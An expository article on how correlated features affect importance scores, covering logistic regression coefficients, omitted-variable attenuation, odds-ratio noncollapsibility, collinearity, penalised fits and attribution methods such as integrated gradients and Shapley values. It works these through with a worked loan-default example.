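# Importance Scores under Correlated Features in Logistic Models and Neural Networks

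## Correlated features, importance scores and the ways to remove a feature

An importance score is a number meant to measure how much one feature, or one internal component, matters to a predictive model or to one of its predictions. Statisticians have long read regression coefficients in this way. Researchers who work with neural networks have devised many other scores, because a network has no coefficient to read. In both cases, when two features carry overlapping information, the score either one receives depends on how the method handles the other, and two methods can disagree even when both are computed correctly. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a random forest (an average over many decision trees) predicts daily bicycle rentals from weather and calendar data. One standard method, which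 shuffles a feature's values and records how much worse the predictions become, ranks the features differently from another, which retrains the forest without the feature.

### A logistic model with two features

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether a borrower will default from two features: x₁, the borrower's debt relative to income, and x₂, the share of the credit card limit in use. The lender standardises both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation ρ measures the direction and strength of their linear relation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the features follow a joint normal distribution. A borrower one standard deviation above average in card use is then, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above average in debt relative to income.

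If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A logistic model is linear on this scale:

logit(p) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

The model has no constant term, so a borrower who is average in both respects has even odds of default. This is unrealistic for loans, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the logit when x₁ rises by one unit and x₂ stays fixed. Exponentiating β₁ gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change, as the primer *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* explains. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5, one more unit of debt multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, and one more unit of card use multiplies them by about 1.65. A borrower with x₁ = x₂ = 1 has a logit of 1.5, or a default probability of 0.82.

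The coefficient of x₁ compares borrowers who differ in debt but have the same card use, x₂. Borrowers who differ by a full unit in debt usually differ in card use as well. Among borrowers with identical card use, debt has a standard deviation of only 0.6, so the data provide less information about this comparison than the overall spread of x₁ suggests.

### What a neural network has in place of a coefficient

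A logistic regression computes the logit as a weighted sum of the features. A neural network adds intermediate steps, called layers, between the features and the logit. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network would be a logistic model.

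Even in a network with only two hidden units, a feature may have no single coefficient. Suppose the first unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), the second computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the logit is the first activation plus half of the second. For a borrower at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, both units are active, and the logit rises by 1.5 per unit of x₁. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the second unit outputs zero and the rate is 1. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −0.5, both units output zero, and a small change in x₁ has no effect on the logit. Feature x₁ has one weight into each unit, but no single weight or fixed combination of weights gives its effect on the prediction, because that effect depends on the borrower's values of x₁ and x₂.

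Language models also contain attention heads. They process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a list of activations at each position. An attention head uses these activations to compute how strongly each position should draw on the others, then moves information between positions in those proportions. Because the proportions change with every text, the model is even further from having a fixed weight for each input.

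### Ways to remove a feature

Most scores for networks are therefore computed by removing a feature and measuring what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified this principle in 26 existing methods and classified them by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine (such as a single prediction or the average error over a data set) and how they condense the results into a score. When features are correlated, most of the problems come from how the feature is removed. A model that expects two numbers cannot run on one, so removing x₁ always requires a convention for what replaces it. The main conventions give the following results for the borrower at x₁ = x₂ = 1, whose full logit is 1.5.

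| Operation | What happens to x₁ | Do the model's parameters change? | Does the input stay realistic? | Logit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | The lender trains a new model on x₂ alone | Yes | Yes | About 1.2 |
| Replacement by zero or the mean | It becomes 0 | No | Not always | 0.5 |
| Replacement by a random draw | It takes another borrower's value | No | Often not, if the features correlate | 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 |
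| Averaging given the other features | It varies over the values that fit x₂ = 1 | No | Yes | 1.3 |
| Ablation | Nothing; an activation inside a network changes instead | No | The input does; the internal state may not | None: a logistic model has no hidden part |

Refitting avoids unrealistic inputs. The new model does not take x₁ as an input, and, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, methods that retrain the model evaluate it only at points from the original distribution of the features. However, the resulting scores no longer describe the original model alone. Covert and colleagues note that the predictions of the separate models do not derive from the model trained on all the features. They also note that when features are removed one at a time, each member of a correlated group can score close to zero even if the group as a whole matters a great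 deal, because the remaining members compensate for the missing one.

Zero and the mean coincide here only because the lender standardised the features. In an image, zero may be a black pixel, and a black patch is itself visible. Covert and colleagues show that justifying the mean as a replacement value requires independent features and a linear model. The loan model is linear on the logit scale, but its features are not independent. For the borrower at x₂ = 1, a debt figure of 0 is somewhat low but plausible. For someone at x₂ = 2.5, the expected debt figure is 2, and 0 is more than three standard deviations below that.

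Replacing x₁ with a random draw from the whole population preserves the distribution of x₁ but breaks its link to x₂. Among the lender's real borrowers, about one in 640 has values of x₁ and x₂ more than two units apart, compared with about one in six after shuffling. Hooker and Mentch give a starker example. If a model includes both pregnancy and gender, shuffling pregnancy to assess its importance means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data provide no information about such points, so the result depends on how the particular model extrapolates.

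This problem also affects models that are linear in their features. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interaction terms to simulated data in which x₂ was a nearly exact copy of x₁ and neither was related to the outcome. The fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, whose two parts nearly cancel on real inputs. Shuffling either one breaks this cancellation and increases the model's errors, so both irrelevant features appear important. The scores are correct about the fitted formula, which contains both features, but badly misleading about the data.

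Averaging over a removed feature given the other features uses only plausible combinations of values. For the borrower at x₂ = 1, the values of x₁ centre on 0.8, so the average logit is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Covert and colleagues prove that this is the only way of extending a fixed model to missing features that is consistent with the laws of probability for the actual distribution of the data. They also prove that if the full and refitted models both predict as well as their inputs allow, averaging the full model's predicted probabilities in this way gives exactly the refitted model's prediction. This result requires averaging probabilities rather than logits. The borrower's average probability is 0.77, which corresponds to a logit of about 1.2 rather than 1.3, because the function that converts logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

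Nobody knows the conditional distribution of thousands of pixels or words, so estimating this kind of average requires a second model. An alternative is to hide features at random during training, using zero to mark a missing value. Covert and colleagues show that replacing a feature with zero then approximates the conditional average, whereas in an ordinary network the same zero is just an unusual input.

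Ablation replaces values inside the network. The 26 methods in *Explaining by Removing* concern input features, but the same idea applies to activations. The later layers are a function of the activations that reach them, so a researcher can overwrite one of those activations as if it were a feature. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods for components (neurons, attention heads or whole layers) are fundamentally similar to those for inputs. The concern about realism also applies to components, because even when the input text is ordinary, the overwritten activation and its neighbours can form a combination that no text would produce.

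### Three questions behind a score

None of these operations is correct for every purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the dispute over them to people wanting different things from a score.

A person may want to know which features a particular model uses, as when a rejected loan applicant asks which figures lowered his chances under the bank's formula. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit among features. The marginal version averages over missing features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version averages over them given the known ones. They then replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their means and recorded the fall in the model's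 logit of default. The marginal ranking produced a much larger fall. This test favors the marginal ranking, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its mean. Still, the result confirms that a conditional score is a poor guide to changing a given model's output.

Another question is what information the data contain, regardless of which model uses it. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. They left out body mass index, but the conditional Shapley values still gave it some of the credit because it correlates with features that the model did use. This is wrong as a description of the model, but it may be what someone needs when checking whether a model uses other features as a substitute for an excluded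 sensitive attribute.

Ewald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information. A doctor may want to know whether a biomarker helps predict a disease on its own, or whether it still helps once she has all the other test results. No single score can reveal both kinds of association. If β₂ is 0 in the loan model, card use still predicts default when the lender knows nothing else, because it tracks debt, but it adds nothing once the lender knows the debt.

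The remaining question is which changes to the features would change the actual outcome. Covert and colleagues distinguish the causes of a model's output from the causes of the event it predicts, and warn that observational data are rarely enough to identify the latter. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds that changing one feature may change another, which most scores ignore. A borrower who pays off a card lowers both x₂ and x₁, since card balances are part of total debt, so a score that holds x₁ constant describes a change he cannot make. And if high debt and heavy card use only reflect a lost job, he could improve both figures with a loan from his family, which would lower the model's logit but leave his risk of default much the same. Refitting and replacement cannot detect this difference, because doing so requires an experiment or causal knowledge from outside the data.

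### Fixed models and refitted models

Setting x₁ to zero or shuffling it changes the fitted loan model's predictions but not its coefficients, so β₂ stays at 0.5. If the lender instead fits a new model without x₁, the coefficient of x₂ rises to about 1.2. Most of that rise is the proxy effect, in which the coefficient of card use picks up part of the effect of the missing debt figure because the two are correlated.

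Most importance scores for neural networks are computed without refitting the model. Zhang and colleagues describe feature attribution as working on a finished model without altering its parameters, and internal components are also scored mainly after training. A statistician who finds that a coefficient more than doubled after dropping a variable has therefore run a different experiment from a machine-learning researcher who finds that the output barely moved after an ablation. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses "algorithm reliance" for comparisons between models formed by dropping a feature, and "model reliance" for how much one fixed model relies on a feature. Its simulated example includes several classifiers that fit the same 300 points well but depend on the first feature to different degrees. A score can therefore be accurate for one fixed model but not for another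 that is equally good.

A like-for-like comparison would refit both logistic models and networks, or neither. Researchers seldom refit networks because it takes so much computation. Covering every subset of d features requires 2ᵈ models, which is four for the lender and over a million for twenty features, and training a large language model even once takes a lot of computation. Averaging given the other features falls between refitting and not refitting, because it keeps the parameters fixed but still credits x₂ for its information about x₁. The resulting score can therefore show something very like a proxy effect without any retraining of the network.

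## What happens to logistic coefficients when a correlated predictor is dropped

When the lender refits the loan model without debt, the coefficient on card use rises from 0.5 to about 1.2. The proxy effect raises it, as it would in an ordinary linear regression, and attenuation lowers it slightly. Attenuation, which does not occur in linear regression, occurs in a logistic model even when the dropped feature is uncorrelated with the remaining ones.

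### The linear rule

Suppose for a moment that the outcome is a quantity, such as the sum a borrower fails to repay, and that it equals β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus random noise. An analyst drops x₂. Because both features have standard deviation 1, x₂ splits into a part that x₁ predicts and a remainder v:

x₂ = ρx₁ + v

The remainder has variance 1 − ρ² and no correlation with x₁. Substituting this into the equation for the outcome gives

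y = (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁ + (β₂v + noise)

The coefficient of x₁ is now β₁ + ρβ₂, where ρβ₂ is the proxy effect. The remaining term, β₂v, becomes part of the noise. It makes the predictions less precise but does not change the slope, so if ρ is 0, the coefficient of x₁ is still β₁ after x₂ is dropped.

The same substitution works on the logit, which becomes (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁ + β₂v, but a logistic model has no adjustable noise term to absorb β₂v. Borrowers with the same x₁ differ in v and so have different probabilities of default, and a model with only x₁ fits the average of those probabilities. Each value of v shifts the S-shaped curve of probability against x₁ to the left or right, and averaging the shifted curves gives a flatter one. The logistic coefficient measures the curve's steepness, so it is smaller in magnitude than β₁ + ρβ₂. Norton (2012) draws the same contrast for economists in *Log Odds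 and Ends*, noting that omitted variables that are independent of the included ones leave least-squares estimates unchanged but change logit estimates.

### The logistic formula

In *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, Matthews and Badi (2014) worked out how much smaller a logistic coefficient becomes when a predictor is dropped. Their model has a treatment and any number of normally distributed covariates (background features such as age or a blood measurement), but the argument is easier to follow with two features and no treatment.

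Software fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero gives the score equations. They require the predicted probabilities to have the same average as the outcomes, and also the same average after multiplication by each feature in the model. In an unlimited sample, the coefficient β₁* of the model without x₂ therefore solves

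E[x₁ · expit(β₁*x₁)] = E[x₁ · expit(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂)]

where expit is the function that turns a logit back into a probability and E is the average over the population. Matthews and Badi use the term "least false value" for the solution, since a model without x₂ is wrong whatever coefficient it has.

The equation has no exact solution in simple terms. The logistic curve, though, is very close to a rescaled normal one: expit(u) ≈ Φ(cu), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and c = 16√3/(15π), about 0.588. After this replacement both averages have exact expressions for normal features, and the equation becomes

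β₁* / √(1 + c²β₁*²) = (β₁ + ρβ₂) / √(1 + c²V)

Here V is the variance of the full logit, β₁² + β₂² + 2ρβ₁β₂. It can also be written as (β₁ + ρβ₂)² + β₂²(1 − ρ²), the part that x₁ accounts for plus the part due to v. Squaring both sides and solving for β₁* gives

β₁* ≈ (β₁ + ρβ₂) / √(1 + c²β₂²(1 − ρ²)), with c² ≈ 0.346

The numerator is the coefficient given by the linear rule, including the proxy effect. The denominator attenuates it, and grows with the size of the dropped coefficient and with the variance of x₂ that x₁ does not explain. When the lender drops debt, the subscripts swap. The numerator is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3, the denominator is √(1 + 0.346 × 0.36) = 1.06, and the new coefficient of card use is 1.23.

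| Coefficient of the feature kept | Coefficient of the feature dropped | ρ | Linear rule | Logistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 (card use) | 1 (debt) | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| 1 (debt) | 0.5 (card use) | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

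When both coefficients equal 1 and the correlation is near 0.16, the proxy effect and the attenuation cancel, so the coefficient of x₁ stays at 1 after x₂ is dropped. An analyst might wrongly conclude that x₂ was irrelevant or unrelated to x₁. At higher correlations the proxy effect is much larger than the attenuation, partly because the attenuation fades. As ρ approaches 1, x₁ carries nearly all the information in x₂, so little is left to flatten the curve.

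Only the proxy effect can make a zero coefficient nonzero or reverse a coefficient's sign. If x₁ has a coefficient of zero in the full model, dropping a strongly correlated x₂ changes it to 0.75. With coefficients of 1 on x₁ and −2 on x₂, x₁ raises the odds among borrowers with the same x₂ but appears to lower them once x₂ is dropped. With coefficients of 0.8 and −1, the coefficient on x₁ falls to zero when x₂ is dropped. In that case x₁ is a suppressor, a feature that contributes to the full model but predicts nothing by itself.

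For someone who reads coefficients as importance scores, attenuation is less of a worry than the proxy effect, as long as all the scores come from one model. The formula for attenuation divides all the remaining coefficients by the same number, so it does not change their signs or their ranking within the refitted model. The proxy effect adds a different amount to each coefficient, depending on how well that feature helps to predict the dropped one, and can reorder them completely.

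### How accurate the formula is

Matthews and Badi tested the approximation by simulating samples of two million from a full model and fitting the reduced model to each. The coefficient they checked is the one for treatment. Random assignment leaves the treatment uncorrelated with the covariates, so the test covers the denominator of the formula and leaves the proxy effect untested. In one set-up the true treatment coefficient is 0.5, one covariate stays in the model and another, correlated at 0.5 with the first, is missing. When both covariates have coefficients of 0.5, the simulated treatment coefficient is 0.482 and the formula gives 0.485. When they have coefficients of 2, the figures are 0.347 and 0.350. (One published entry, 0.330 for a case with three missing covariates, does not follow from the formula. A second table in the paper gives 0.446 for the same case, and that does.)

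The approximation is less accurate when the outcome is very common or very rare. With two covariates missing and an intercept of 4, about 98% of people have the outcome. The formula still predicts 0.446, but the simulation gives 0.488, which is close to no attenuation. By symmetry, the same holds when only 2% of people have the outcome, which is a more plausible default rate than the even odds of the loan model. For a real lender, the coefficient of card use would therefore probably rise to nearly 1.3.

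The prediction is also less accurate when the missing covariate is skewed and has a large effect. For a log-normal covariate with a coefficient of 2, the simulation gives 0.403, compared with a predicted 0.350. With a coefficient of 0.5, the difference is only 0.003. Matthews and Badi consider a coefficient of 2 unlikely in practice for a covariate with unit variance.

Mood's *Logistic Regression*, a 2010 article for sociologists, provides a check on the coefficient of a continuous feature. Mood generated 1,000 data sets of 10,000 cases with two uncorrelated normal features, gave x₁ a coefficient of 1, and fitted models without x₂. When the coefficient of x₂ was 0.5, 1 or 2, the average coefficient of x₁ fell to 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61. The formula of Matthews and Badi gives 0.96, 0.86 and 0.65. Mood's formula has the same form but replaces 0.346 with 1/3.29 = 0.304, because it matches the variance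 of the logistic distribution instead of the shape of its curve. It gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67, which are slightly further from the simulated averages. Both formulas understate the attenuation at even odds.

Matthews and Badi used estimates from a trial of penicillamine in 312 patients with a liver disease to illustrate the size of the effect, treating a model with five laboratory measurements as correct. Leaving out all five would shrink the treatment coefficient by about a quarter, while leaving out all but bilirubin would shrink it by about 7%. Bilirubin strongly predicts death and correlates with most of the other four measurements, so including it leaves less variance unexplained.

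### Why odds ratios do not average

Attenuation does not depend on the features being normally distributed or on any approximation. The FDA's guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) illustrates it with an invented trial in which half the patients have a certain biomarker. The risk differences in the last column are calculated from its figures.

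| Patients | Success on the new drug | Success on placebo | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the biomarker | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 | 46.7 points |
| Without it | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 | 21.0 points |
| All | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 | 33.8 points |

The biomarker is equally common in both arms, so nothing confounds the comparison. Even so, the drug multiplies the odds of success by 8 in each biomarker group but by only 4.8 overall. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath (2023), in *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models*, call a measure collapsible if the overall effect is a weighted average of the effects within groups. The risk difference is collapsible, since the overall difference of 33.8 percentage points is the simple average of the differences within the groups, 46.7 and 21.0. The odds ratio is noncollapsible, because any weighted average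 of 8 and 8 is 8, not 4.8.

Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain this by the order of two operations: converting a risk on placebo into a risk on the drug, by multiplying the odds by 8, and averaging over the two groups. If an analyst averages first, the placebo risk is 18.7%, and multiplying those odds by 8 gives a risk of about 65%. Converting first and then averaging gives the true figure of 52.5%. The order matters because the conversion follows a curve. Multiplying the odds by 8 adds many percentage points to a middling risk but few to a risk already near 0 or 1. Daniel and colleagues add that a model needs this curve to keep its predictions between 0 and 1. Risk differences and risk ratios avoid the problem because their conversions are straight lines, but a model built on them can predict probabilities outside that range.

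Van Amsterdam and Ranganath point out that the gap between the two odds ratios widens as the omitted feature becomes a better predictor of the outcome. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (Willard, Golchi and Moodie, 2022) gives an example in which a binary covariate multiplies the odds by 10, and the treatment has an odds ratio of 5 in each group but 4.1 overall. Daniel and colleagues use a far stronger covariate, which moves the logit anywhere between −10 and 10. In their example, an odds ratio of 10 at every level of the covariate shrinks to about 1.6 in the whole population, because most people are already almost certain to have the outcome or almost certain not to, and the treatment can change little for them.

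Matthews and Badi trace the work on randomised trials to Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi, who in 1984 derived an approximation for the attenuation that works when the omitted effects are small. It fails badly when they are large. In one case, it gives −0.970 when the simulated coefficient is 0.206. Neuhaus and Jewell (1993) took a geometric approach and plotted the risk under one treatment against the risk under the other. Their correction depends on how common the outcome is, so it captures how attenuation fades for rare outcomes, which the simpler formula does not account for.

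In linear regression, adjusting a randomised trial for a covariate that predicts the outcome usually makes the estimated treatment effect more precise. Robinson and Jewell (1991) found that in logistic regression the same adjustment raises the standard error or at best leaves it unchanged, yet still makes the trial more likely to detect an effect. Daniel and colleagues explain that the adjusted and unadjusted analyses estimate different quantities. The odds ratio within groups defined by the covariate is further from 1 than the overall odds ratio, by more than enough to make up for the larger standard error.

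### Correlated features in a finite sample

The omission formula applies to an unlimited sample. With limited data, keeping both features makes their coefficients harder to estimate precisely, because few borrowers differ in debt but not in card use.

When both effects are weak, so that every borrower is close to even odds, the variance of each estimated coefficient in a sample of n borrowers is about 4/(n(1 − ρ²)). For 1,000 borrowers, this gives the following standard errors, which measure the typical distance between an estimate and the value an unlimited sample would give.

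| ρ | Each coefficient | Sum of the two | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

As the two features become near-duplicates, the sum of their coefficients becomes easier to estimate, but the split between them becomes much harder. If one estimate is too high, the other is almost certainly too low by a similar amount. If the true coefficients are 1 and 0.5, one sample may give 0.5 and 1, and another 1.9 and −0.4. All three pairs give almost the same predicted defaults, because the two features have nearly equal values for most borrowers. So a coefficient that changes sign between samples is not evidence that the model predicts badly.

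Correlation among predictors, called collinearity, does not bias the estimates, and it harms only the coefficients of the correlated features. The FDA accepts trials that adjust for closely related covariates such as body weight and body mass index, because it cares about the drug's coefficient and not about how the two measurements divide their effect. Importance scores, however, are meant to measure how the effect is divided among the features.

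Dropping one of two nearly identical features removes the instability by changing what the lender estimates. At ρ = 0.99, if the lender drops card use, the coefficient of debt is about 1.49, close to the sum of 1 and 0.5, and the sample is enough to estimate it precisely. If the lender drops debt instead, the coefficient of card use is nearly the same, so neither coefficient shows how the effect divides between the two features.

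Many analysts keep both features and add a penalty on large coefficients to the fitting criterion. An L2 penalty (ridge regression) is proportional to β₁² + β₂², and an L1 penalty (the lasso) is proportional to |β₁| + |β₂|. For near-duplicates, the likelihood hardly changes as long as the sum of the coefficients stays the same, so the penalty determines how that sum is split. If the sum is 1.5, the L2 penalty is smallest when both coefficients are 0.75, and is then half of what it would be with coefficients of 1.5 and 0. The L1 penalty is 1.5 for either split, but it is larger when the coefficients have opposite signs, for example 2.3 for 1.9 and −0.4.

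Suppose the lender has 100 borrowers, ρ is 0.99, and the unpenalised estimates are 1.9 and −0.4. We approximate the log-likelihood with a quadratic that has the curvature found at even odds, and subtract each penalty from the average log-likelihood per borrower. A moderate L2 penalty of 0.0125 times the sum of squares moves the estimates to about 0.82 and 0.61. An L1 penalty of comparable strength, 0.025 times the sum of absolute values, moves them to about 1.40 and exactly 0. When both unpenalised estimates are positive, the L1 penalty lowers them by equal amounts, so the smaller one reaches zero first.

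The L2 result is closer to the true values of 1 and 0.5, but the lender would have obtained much the same split if the true values had been 0.5 and 1, because the penalty causes the even sharing. A coefficient of zero under an L1 penalty does not show that the feature is irrelevant. With a different sample of 100 borrowers, the penalty might have removed debt instead of card use. Engineers often train neural networks with an L2 penalty on the weights, called weight decay, so these networks can also favor sharing weight between duplicates.

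### The dispute over comparing coefficients

If adding or removing any feature changes the other coefficients for two reasons, it is unclear what we can learn by comparing models. Sociologists began to dispute this question after Mood's article appeared. They often start with one feature, add controls, and interpret the fall in its coefficient as the share of the effect that the controls explain.

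Mood's objection starts from a common interpretation of logistic regression, in which each person has an unobserved propensity, equal to a weighted sum of features plus an error, and has the outcome if the propensity exceeds zero. An unobserved propensity has no natural unit, so the model sets one by fixing the variance of the error at 3.29. When an analyst drops a feature, the part of it that the remaining features don't explain joins the error. The true error variance grows, but the model still fixes it at 3.29, so every coefficient shrinks to fit the new unit. In Mood's simulated example, IQ and sex both predict who goes to university and are uncorrelated with each other. Adding sex to the model raises the coefficient of IQ from 0.80 to 0.99. This increase comes from the change of unit, not from sex having hidden part of the effect of IQ, as a sociologist would conclude in a linear regression.

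The objection does not apply when a coefficient falls after a feature is added. The change of unit can only enlarge the other coefficients, so the fall must be due to correlation. When the lender adds debt to a model with card use alone, the coefficient of card use drops from 1.23 to 0.5. Without the change of unit, the drop would have been slightly larger, from 1.3 to 0.5. A rise, or no change, is much harder to interpret.

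Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, a talk replying directly to Mood, denies that the changing unit is a defect. On his view, a probability is an assessment of how likely an event is given certain information, so it exists only relative to a model. Adding a feature therefore produces a different probability, usually closer to 0 or 1, rather than a better estimate of one fixed probability. He argues that effects on the odds should increase as uncertainty falls, which is how odds ratios behave. Buis concedes that comparing coefficients between models with different features is a problem, and says he is unsure how his argument works when new information contradicts the old.

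This leaves less disagreement than the titles suggest. For the lender who has no debt figures, 1.23 is the right coefficient of card use, and calling it a distorted 0.5 would be unfair. It is only the subtraction of one model's coefficient from another's that causes trouble, and on that point Buis and Mood agree. Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, a later paper, drops the unobserved propensity and states plainly that the model itself is not at fault. It breaks the coefficient down into observable quantities:

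coefficient = average marginal effect / (total variance of the outcome × share left unexplained)

The average marginal effect is the change in probability per unit of the feature, averaged over everyone in the data. Dividing it by the feature's coefficient gives the unexplained variance. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the proportion of people who have it. In one of Mood's earlier simulations with uncorrelated features, controlling for x₂ raises the coefficient of x₁ from 0.626 to 1.005, while the average marginal effect barely changes, from 0.143 to 0.142. Half the simulated people have the outcome, so the total variance is 0.25 and the unexplained share falls from about 91% to 57%, which accounts for the larger coefficient.

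Mood's preferred remedy is average marginal effects, which remove the attenuation but leave the proxy effect in place. In the loan model, one more unit of card use at constant debt raises the probability of default by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 23 points in the model without debt. For jointly normal features, the score equations imply that the ratio of the second effect to the first is exactly 1.3 to 0.5, as in the linear rule. For other distributions the match is approximate. The averaging is essential because a marginal effect computed at the mean of the features can change when an uncorrelated feature is added. When 14% of Mood's simulated people have the outcome, adding the uncorrelated x₂ increases the coefficient of x₁ from 0.692 to 1.002 but reduces its marginal effect at the mean from 0.076 to 0.044.

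Karlson, Holm and Breen (2009), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, disagree with Mood about this remedy and consider average partial effects unsuitable for comparing models. They propose a method that separates confounding from rescaling, with a significance test for each. The central step replaces the control variable with the part of it that cannot be predicted from the other feature, so that both versions of the model predict equally well and their coefficients are in the same unit. In the lender's case, with debt as the control, the method gives card use a coefficient of 1.3. The change from 0.5 to 1.23 therefore combines a proxy effect that adds 0.8 with attenuation that subtracts about 0.07. This method is the most direct way to measure how much of a coefficient's change is due to correlation.

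Buis's argument also counts against marginal effects, for a different reason. If effects should grow as information accumulates, a measure that stays constant when a relevant feature enters the model misses that growth. Whether this matters depends on who uses the number. A regulator who wants to know how many more patients will recover needs the population figure, while a doctor with one patient's test results is closer to the case Buis has in mind.

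Standardisation keeps the odds ratio as the measure but computes it for the whole population. In the FDA's description of the procedure for a trial, the analyst fits the full logistic model, predicts every patient's probability of success as if all had received the drug, and averages the predictions. The analyst then repeats this as if all had received placebo and calculates the odds ratio from the two averages. In the invented trial, this changes the odds ratio from 8.0 to 4.8, the same quantity that an analysis without the biomarker estimates. Daniel and colleagues recommend the procedure for making results comparable when studies have adjusted for different covariates, even if the population-wide odds ratio is not what researchers ultimately want to estimate. The FDA asks companies to state in advance which of the two odds ratios they mean to estimate.

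In a randomised trial, every patient could have received either treatment, so each of these predictions concerns a realistic case. In the loan data, the same procedure would assign everyone the same level of card use and leave each borrower's debt unchanged. The resulting coefficient of card use is about 0.43, which is the original 0.5 reduced by attenuation, with no proxy effect. However, it relies on the same implausible borrowers as shuffling does.

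## Attribution formulas applied to the same logistic model

The loan model's logit, x₁ + 0.5x₂, is simple enough that scores from the main attribution methods for neural networks can be calculated by hand. The table shows these scores for the borrower at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with a correlation ρ of 0.8 between debt (x₁) and card use (x₂). The last column shows the score for card use in a model whose logit is x₁ alone, where card use has a coefficient of zero.

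| Method | Formula for feature 1 | Debt | Card use | Card use if β₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | β₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | β₁x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline x′ = 0 | β₁(x₁ − x₁′) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | β₁(x₁ − mean of x₁) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2β₁² | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
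| Leave one covariate out (LOCO) | β₁²(1 − ρ²) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |

Permutation importance and LOCO are averages over all borrowers, so their units differ from those of the other rows. Only the last two formulas contain ρ.

### Scores that ignore the correlation

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. For a linear logit, this is the feature's coefficient, which is the same for every borrower. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the borrower's value for that feature.

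In a network the gradient changes from point to point, so the gradient at the borrower's position may say little about how the output got there. Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline input x′, moving in a straight line from x′ to x, and averaging the gradient along the way:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The gradient of the loan logit is constant, so its average along the path is βᵢ and the score is βᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). If the lender explains the probability instead, the gradient varies along the path, but by the same factor for both features. The rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.82 therefore splits in the same two-to-one ratio as the logit, with 0.21 for debt and 0.11 for card use.

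The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Compared with an average borrower, the borrower at (1, 1) gets 1 for debt and 0.5 for card use. Compared with someone who has the same debt and average card use, the same borrower gets 0 and 0.5. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that input times gradient assumes a baseline of zero, often without the user knowing. They trained a network to estimate the underlying global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures in a climate simulation, and it gave 15.4°C for 2022. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the band between 55°S and 55°N got most of the credit. With the average of 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores accounted for a difference of only 1.3°C, and the Himalayas, eastern Asia and parts of the oceans stood out.

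A Shapley value is computed by revealing a borrower's features one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in the expected output when it appears, and averaging that credit over all possible orders. This is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total, features that contribute equally get equal credit, a feature that never changes the expected output gets none, and credits from two games add when the games are combined. These conditions don't specify how to compute the expected output when some features are hidden. The marginal version averages the hidden features over the whole population. Revealing a debt of 1 then raises the expected logit by 1 whether or not card use is already known. Chen and colleagues give the general result for linear models as βᵢ times the feature's deviation from its mean.

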